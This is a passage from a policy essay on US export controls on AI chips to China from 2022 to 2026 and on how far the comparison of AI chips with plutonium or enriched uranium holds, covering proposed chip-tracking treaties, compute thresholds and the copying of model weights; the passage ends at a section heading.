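Chinese developers say they are short of compute. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations about the race with the United States. At a conference in Beijing that month, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research, while his team used most of its compute just to meet customer demand.

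These people have some reason to exaggerate, because a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model. But their complaint fits the other evidence, and a shortage is awkward to admit to customers and investors.

### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

The US controls depend on all the supply-chain monopolies described earlier. They cover American chips, and also many foreign-made ones, since nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, and it has changed them often:

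| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the fastest AI chips to China and restricts chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips designed to fall just below the first limits |
| December 2024 | Adds 140 companies to the blacklist and restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Sets worldwide limits on chip exports (the AI Diffusion Rule), which BIS stops enforcing in May |
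| April to July 2025 | Stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allows them again |
| January 2026 | Allows sales of the H200, a much better chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting out chips to Chinese companies abroad |

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, called the first US controls on chip exports to China a landmark in relations between the two countries. The controls had an obvious gap, because they covered a chip only if it was fast and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell China the H800, which had slower links, for another year, and DeepSeek used H800s for V3.

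CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on the speed of links between chips and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS also misjudged what Chinese factories could make. In September 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor well beyond the level the controls were meant to allow.

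China also controls materials that chipmakers need. It has about 90% of the rare earths used to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). This control has already helped it get some chips. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China in 2025 to get shipments of critical materials moving again. Overall, though, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

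The January 2026 rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, set conditions on sales to China. These sales must not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers receive. To send China three million H200s, Nvidia would therefore have to ship at least six million to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million in one year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

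In July 2026, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China, despite US export approvals (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government was also holding chips back. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

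Sales then picked up briefly. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. If each chip cost $30,000, that is about 80,000 H200s, which have the same computing speed as H100s. One quarter of sales would have added about as much compute as all of Horinger.

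### The November 2026 rule on renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to give BIS clear authority over remote access, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill had not become law by early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among pending legislation.

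BIS issued a rule without waiting for the bill. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November and regulates the export of chips rather than their rental. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

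"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its listed speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in four months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them ten years. The rule adds together data centres that operate as one system, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between linked buildings.

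Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

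Early signs suggest that it matters. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. If Chinese companies lose much of the capacity they rent from these operators, they will find it harder to keep up in 2027 than in any earlier year.

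### Do the controls hold China back?

The controls have almost certainly left China with less compute, and worse chips, than it would otherwise have. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has fallen over time, according to Epoch AI, though American hyperscalers' enormous spending would have reduced it anyway. Lack of money may also explain some of the gap, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Chinese buyers have gone to great trouble to get American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, which they would be unlikely to do if they didn't need more chips or couldn't afford them.

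It is less clear whether the controls have made Chinese models worse. Their average lag of seven months hasn't clearly widened as the rules have become stricter. Distillation, stockpiled chips and gaps in the rules may partly explain this. Another possible reason is that a compute shortage hinders developers less in making one good model than in running experiments and serving many customers. Lin's account of his team's problems supports this explanation.

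Several people think that China is getting around the controls. A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome them, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Huawei sells these chips and its projected output doesn't support the claim. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* makes the more modest claim that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, which fits DeepSeek's and Meituan's experience. The controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to fix the software for domestic chips, which they might never have done if they could buy Nvidia's.

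The amount of compute China has depends on Beijing's decisions as well as Washington's. The Chinese government restricted imports of H200 chips, presumably to protect the market for domestic chips, so China had less compute in 2026 than it could have had. If the United States dropped its controls, China would probably buy many more chips, but not as many as its developers want.

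## The comparison of AI chips with plutonium

The US export controls assume that a government can hold back a rival's AI by holding back its chips. Governments have long tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in a similar way, by controlling the material that goes into them. Some people therefore compare AI chips with plutonium or enriched uranium. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

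1. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and nobody can build frontier AI without a lot of compute.
2. Knowledge spreads in both fields, because people publish, change jobs, spy and copy each other.
3. The physical input spreads much more slowly, because only a few countries or companies can build the plants that make it.
4. Because the input is physical, somebody can count it, guard it and refuse to sell it.
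5. So whoever controls the input largely decides who gets the technology.

### Why a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and those split other nuclei. Every type of nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. The most common such materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

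Mined uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which can't sustain a nuclear explosion, and less than 1% uranium-235, which can. The two are almost identical chemically, so enrichment, the process of separating them, relies on their slight difference in weight. Plants now usually do this by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Uranium counts as highly enriched once 20% of it is uranium-235, though weapons typically use about 90%.

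Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so people have to make it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes how they do this by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then reprocessing the spent fuel. In the reactor, a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 over the following days. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a plant can separate them chemically. But spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to do this by remote control behind thick shielding. American scientists developed reprocessing during the Second World War, and some of the plutonium went into the Nagasaki bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

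### Was material really the main barrier?

The budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, suggests that it was. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the costs up to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost, in dollars of the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
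| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Raw materials, heavy water and overheads | $167 million | 9% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's cost. That slightly overstates the cost of producing fissile material, since Oak Ridge also housed the headquarters and a laboratory. Hanford and the three enrichment plants alone accounted for 74%. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the share at some 80% and argues that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. He writes that German physicists weren't far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to producing the material on an industrial scale.

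However, a budget can't prove that design was easy. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the United States was also paying for three enrichment methods at once. A country that already knew the best method wouldn't have to do that.

The Nth Country Experiment tested how hard it is to design a nuclear weapon. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, hired two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. It asked them to design a bomb that would give a small country significant military power. They could use only unclassified information, but they received some basic help with computing and technical questions.

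The physicists chose a plutonium implosion design, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium to start a runaway chain reaction. This is harder to design than a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. They finished in 1967, after three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently found the design credible and thought the physicists would have finished a gun-type bomb sooner.

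The experiment is strong evidence that a country with a few good physicists can work out a basic bomb design. It doesn't prove that the bomb would have worked, because nobody built it, and the declassified report is too heavily censored for outsiders to check the experts' judgement.

Knowledge does matter for producing plutonium. Wellerstein points out that after the war the US government published much of the physics but left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the production plants. Chipmaking is similar, in that anyone can read about how a lithography machine works, but only ASML knows how to make one that uses extreme ultraviolet light.

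### How much plutonium is enough, and how much exists

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. At that rate, a 25-megawatt reactor would need about 320 days to make 8 kilograms.

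The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out somebody making a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacturing. Moore (2025) says in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that people often mistake this for the minimum needed to make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and Moore thinks the cost makes any change politically difficult. So even in the nuclear case, the threshold depends partly on what inspectors can afford.

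The world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the independent International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). That is about 71,000 significant quantities. Around 140 tonnes were in weapons or available for them, mostly in Russia (88 tonnes) and the United States (38 tonnes). Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owned 44 tonnes, or about 5,500 significant quantities.

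Owning the material therefore doesn't make a country a nuclear power, and a system of controls has to track what owners do with it. But the existing system covers only roughly a tenth of all weapon-usable material. About 165 tonnes of the plutonium were under international safeguards or monitoring, along with about 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Most of the rest belongs to countries that already have nuclear weapons.

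### What corresponds to what

Writers disagree about which part of the nuclear industry AI chips resemble, but most compare them with something in uranium production. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they compare protecting model weights with protecting weapons secrets. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

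Sastry and colleagues offer two other versions in their appendix on uranium. Their diagram sets making chips beside mining, and training a model beside enrichment. A chip then corresponds to yellowcake, the concentrated ore that goes into an enrichment plant. A footnote gives a more exact version, in which the chip is a centrifuge:

| Version | AI chip | Data centre | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
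| Hendrycks and colleagues | Enriched uranium | None given | Weapons secrets |
| Sastry and colleagues, diagram | Yellowcake | Enrichment plant | Enriched uranium |
| Sastry and colleagues, footnote | Centrifuge | Enrichment plant | Enriched uranium |

The footnote's comparison with centrifuges describes the process best. A centrifuge remains usable after uranium passes through it, just as a chip remains usable after processing data, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium.

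This version also allows a calculation that nuclear inspectors care about. "Breakout time" is the shortest time in which a country could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the work required (W), the number of machines (n) and the work each machine does per unit of time (r):

t = W / (n × r)

The same formula gives the length of a training run. If W is 10^26 FLOP, for example, 100,000 H100s take 29 days at the efficiency assumed throughout.

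The choice of comparison affects policy. If a chip is like enriched uranium, the main task is to know who has how many. If it's like a centrifuge, inspectors also need to know what the chip is doing, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Somebody must also guard the product, since a thief who has the enriched uranium doesn't need the centrifuges.

In some ways, plutonium is more like AI chips than uranium is. Like a chip, it is manufactured, so a country can't get it just by mining. It is also a by-product of ordinary civilian activity, because any reactor that runs on uranium fuel makes some. Britain has declared 117 tonnes of civilian plutonium, and France has declared 100. AI chips likewise do mostly ordinary work, such as choosing advertisements, but their owners could put them to more worrying uses.

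Uranium is a better comparison than plutonium for setting a threshold. Power stations use uranium with little uranium-235 and bombs need a lot, so the degree of enrichment is a natural parallel to a model's capability or its training compute. The IAEA's rules have no such scale for plutonium and apply the same 8-kilogram figure to nearly all of it.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while an AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees this as an advantage for anyone trying to control chips, because a country can't stay at the frontier by stockpiling them and has to keep buying new ones from the suppliers.

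### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate the inputs, and the trained model that results, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
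| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Made by few | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is mostly sound.

A frontier training run is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a building with enormous power and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Sastry and colleagues warn that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that inspectors can't learn what a data centre is running just by finding it. Epoch AI's public list of sites covers less than half of the world's AI compute, but a government with its own satellites and spies could probably find more.

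AI chips are excludable, which means people can be prevented from using them. To use a chip, a person must have it or rent it from somebody who does, and the holder can always unplug it. Two customers also can't use the same computing time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has read a paper can share the algorithm it describes. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

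AI chips can be quantified in a way that talent can't, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. This lets governments set numerical limits, such as the US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies.

Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one. Belfield concludes that the supply of chips is easier to monitor than the supply of fissile material. He may well be right about new chips, but the comparison is with equipment and other nuclear-related goods, not with plutonium itself.

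The comparison weakens in the last column of the table. In the centrifuge version, the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and detect. But a model is a file, and Sastry and colleagues rate it low for how easily it can be measured or detected.

### What people propose to do with chips

Sastry and colleagues think the nuclear record is encouraging. Few countries have built nuclear weapons and no terrorist has ever used one. They give some of the credit to decades of record-keeping, inspections and export controls. That seems fair, although nobody knows how many countries and terrorists would have succeeded without these measures, and North Korea built a bomb despite them.

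They suggest considering something similar for chips, with a record of each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Other proposals go further and differ a lot in who would be denied chips.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars countries from exporting nuclear material to states that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Under the agreement, only countries that regulate frontier AI and pass checks by a new international agency could import large numbers of advanced chips. He, Sastry and colleagues estimate that this would affect only about one in 400,000 chips. Setting up the system would take time. The IAEA opened in 1957 but didn't agree its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

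What Hendrycks and colleagues call "compute security" aims to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and would report any later transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. Somebody would also verify the disposal of worn-out chips.

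Unlike plutonium, chips could help to enforce the controls on them. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from known landmarks, accurately enough to identify the country, and shut down if it had been moved across a border without permission. It could also stop working unless its supplier regularly renewed an electronic licence. Hendrycks and colleagues say these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

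*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence between rival great powers, in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. It doesn't assume that controls like those on plutonium would keep chips from China. It also expresses the hope that China would guard its own chips, much as the United States helped Russia to secure loose nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. China's own protection would be essential because the international system doesn't provide guards. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the IAEA has no legal authority over how countries protect nuclear material from theft.

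Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that compute determines an AI's capabilities much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, citing a correlation of over 95% between compute and test scores. That figure probably overstates the link. A correlation of 95% would mean that compute accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores, but in the study of 809 models described earlier, it accounted for 32%.

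**Everyone.** The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

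- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

The first limit is less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek V3, so it would stop people from training new frontier models, though they could still use existing ones. The third limit is small enough to make secret training very slow. At the efficiency assumed throughout, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

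The limits on chips wouldn't work for long if AI methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year, then after three years 16 chips could do what takes about 430 today. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better AI algorithms.

Breakout time is a bigger weakness. A country that left the treaty and seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and note that breakout could take a decade or more if countries had scrapped their chips and the factories that make them. Their proposed treaty keeps the chips so that people can still use today's AI, and relies on inspectors and the threat of enforcement to deter cheating. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

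In January 2026, the US government was opening the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling such chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This goes further than the other comparisons, because it likens the chip to a finished bomb. A chip is at most an ingredient, and China already had large numbers of them. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the opposite interest and rejects the comparison.

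### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a powerful new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The comparison of chips with fissile material is only one of the analogies they draw, and it appears mainly in the works on security and international agreements.

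Hatz finds that much of this work doesn't depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. She identifies three uses:

- **Concepts.** Nuclear strategists developed ideas such as deterrence, which others can adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues' threat of mutual sabotage is an example.
- **Warnings.** In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups Hatz reviews, conclude that a country won't accept an agreement that locks in its rival's lead.
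- **Ambition.** Because governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s, it's easier to propose something as drastic for AI.

The warning about the Baruch Plan applies to chips. The United States has over 70% of the world's AI compute, so China could easily see a treaty that froze everyone's holdings as an attempt to keep it behind.

Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. The review is therefore a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, but we can't use it to estimate how many of them think the comparison is bad.

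Her defence of the comparison also works better for some uses than for others. A concept like deterrence can be helpful even if chips are nothing like plutonium. But the plans to track and restrict chips assume that what worked for fissile material will work for chips, which requires chips to share the properties that made nuclear controls effective.

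## Where AI chips differ from plutonium

Critics say that AI chips lack several of those properties. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET make this case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no input governments can control as tightly as plutonium, and that its strategic value rises gradually.

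Nvidia's Jensen Huang has more bluntly called the comparison "lunacy". A third critic, thedavidsj, writes in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, that chips are not like uranium. This critic claims to have played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, and still supports some of them.

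Horowitz and Kahn expect chip controls to leak too much to work, while the LessWrong post warns that strict controls would give whoever ran them far too much power.

### There is no critical mass

A lump of plutonium below a certain mass, called the critical mass, can't sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape before they split another nucleus. A country with only half the plutonium its bomb design needs can't build that bomb.

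By contrast, halving a model's training compute lowers a score of 50% to about 44%, at the average rate in the study of 809 models described earlier. Horowitz and Kahn see the same difference in strategy, where even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs.

Laws still set compute thresholds along this gradual slope. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, covers models above 10^26. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the first model above California's threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the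 start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 across its scenarios.

The projection for 2027 may be too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is also a problem for California's law, because some of those models were at the frontier and its compute threshold would miss them.

The EU's line does no better. It catches GPT-4, from 2023, but misses Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model that scores about as well as Grok 4. (The European Commission can designate a model below the line, which helps if somebody notices it in time.)

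One reply is that a compute threshold, like other legal limits, can be useful without marking a natural boundary, because it only has to pick out the developers that deserve a closer look. Speed limits save lives even though nothing special happens to a car at 100 kilometres an hour. The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium is also partly an administrative choice.

If that is its purpose, though, a regulator could pick out the developers directly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Anthropic would then be covered however much compute its latest model took to train. California partly takes this approach, because its heavier duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

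AI chips have no critical mass, which also weakens Huang's argument that China has already passed any threshold of compute that Americans might worry about. He made the argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he also said that Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, took a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*.

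He is probably right that China could carry out one such run. Dylan Patel's estimate of under 200 megawatts for two months corresponds to at most 240,000 H100-equivalents, and China had around two million at the end of 2025. But Dwarkesh Patel answered that his argument didn't depend on a threshold. More compute means a better model and more copies of it running, so each additional chip helps.

If AI capability rises gradually, Dwarkesh Patel's answer is better. Controls that leak can still be worth having, because a rival with half as many chips can do less. Leaky controls on plutonium are much more dangerous, since a few lost kilograms can be enough for a bomb.

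### Would superintelligence bring the threshold back?

Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than humans at every kind of thinking. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could have an all-or-nothing effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If they are wrong to doubt it, the last few chips needed to reach superintelligence would matter enormously, much like the last kilogram of plutonium needed for a bomb.

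An essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy, argues that such a threshold would still be hard to use in policy because superintelligence would be hard to detect. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials refused to believe it. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence, and its own developers might take a while to agree that they had built it. The essay adds that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy, so the effects may not be sudden either.

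With a capability threshold, inspectors also wouldn't know how many chips to look for. Physicists could estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs before anyone had built one. Nobody can say whether superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP or 10^30, or whether more compute would be enough. Treaty drafters can only set a limit well below the dangerous level, as Scher and colleagues do with 10^24 FLOP, and accept that it will also forbid a lot of harmless work.

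### Anyone with the weights can copy a model

A thief can steal a model's weights by copying them, without depriving the owner of them, which is impossible with plutonium. The thief can then make a thousand more copies, and every copy carries the benefit of all the compute that went into training.

DeepSeek V3 shows how large that benefit is. Its 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so nine H100s can hold them and run the model. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, so it would have taken about 35 years on those nine chips.

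In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on scarce physical inputs, but think the important similarities end there. They write that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Weights can also leak. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers.

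The spread of Chinese models in American companies shows that copying leaves little trace. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China jointly reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's three main examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

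IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some idea of the scale:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It thinks that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.
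- Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

No chips or money crossed a border for this, so it would not appear in customs records or sales figures. American companies already had plenty of chips, but a company in a country under export controls could download the same files.

A model can be partly copied without its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. There is still little public evidence on how much, as explained in the discussion of distillation.

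One good reply is that somebody has to train a model before anyone can copy it, and that still takes a lot of compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post from July 2026, says the newest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train. Another good reply is that companies may no longer want to give models away if they cost $10 billion in 2030.

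The post defends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the group behind AI 2027. Under Plan A, large companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030. Governments would enforce this on a few developers and wouldn't need to search anybody's computer for old models.

The $100 million figure may make the number of possible developers look too small. At DeepSeek V3's cost per operation, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost about $10 million. Experiments would add several times that, but many companies and most governments could afford the total.

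The other reply is that a copied model's usefulness depends on the chips available to run it. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and somebody with nine H100s can't do anything similar. Compute therefore limits how much work a stolen model can do, but that limit offers much less protection when one good answer is enough to cause harm.

The comparison with plutonium fails most clearly once a dangerous model exists. Controls on chips can delay the making of such a model, but they can't get it back. Inspectors could seize a country's plutonium and dismantle its bombs, but they could never be sure they had found every copy of a model.

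### The amount of compute needed keeps falling

Official figures for the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb differ only by a factor of two, whereas the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard has fallen about 2.8-fold a year, by the estimate used earlier.

If a result takes Q chips today and the requirement falls g-fold a year, then after t years it takes Q ÷ g^t. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 11,000 H100s nine months. With g = 2.83, developers could get the same result in nine months with these numbers of chips:

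| Years from now | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 490 |
| 5 | 61 |

After a little over six years, the requirement would fall to the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring. It will probably take longer, because some of the best methods work well only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Data centres keep growing. In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could carry out 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4.

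Regulators therefore face a dilemma about legal thresholds. To keep covering models of the same ability, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^23 within three years. But Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold will soon cover a very large number of models, so regulators may need to raise it to keep the work manageable. Raising it makes sense if they want to watch whichever developers are ahead, but they have to lower it if they want to stop people from reaching a fixed, dangerous level of ability.

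Nuclear history is somewhat reassuring, because officials once expected bombs to get cheaper too. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Only four of the eight built nuclear weapons (China, India, Israel and South Africa), and South Africa later gave them up.

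Falling costs therefore don't make the spread of a technology inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and many countries decided they were safer without them. But McNamara was worried that the cost of nuclear weapons would fall two- to fivefold in total, and the cost of AI falls that much in a year or two. A country can also forgo nuclear weapons without giving up much else, whereas few will decide to do without AI.

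Export controls can delay competitors even if they can't hold them back for ever. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and say the real question is how to use that time.

Dwarkesh Patel gave Huang the example of Mythos, Anthropic's model, which is good at finding software flaws. American developers were the first to build a model with this level of skill, and Anthropic held back Mythos's general release so that companies and the government could fix their software first. If a Chinese company had built such a model earlier and released it widely, attackers could have had it before those fixes were made.

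There is little time for this, because open-weight models are only about half a year behind closed ones at hacking. The Astral Codex Ten post forecast that open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months of July 2026. So far the public seems to have noticed little harm. The share of American adults who said they had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise between Epoch AI's June and September polls.

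Restricting chips alone can therefore delay an AI capability by months or a few years, which is useful if somebody uses that time to prepare, but it can't keep the capability permanently out of reach.

### Most chips do ordinary work

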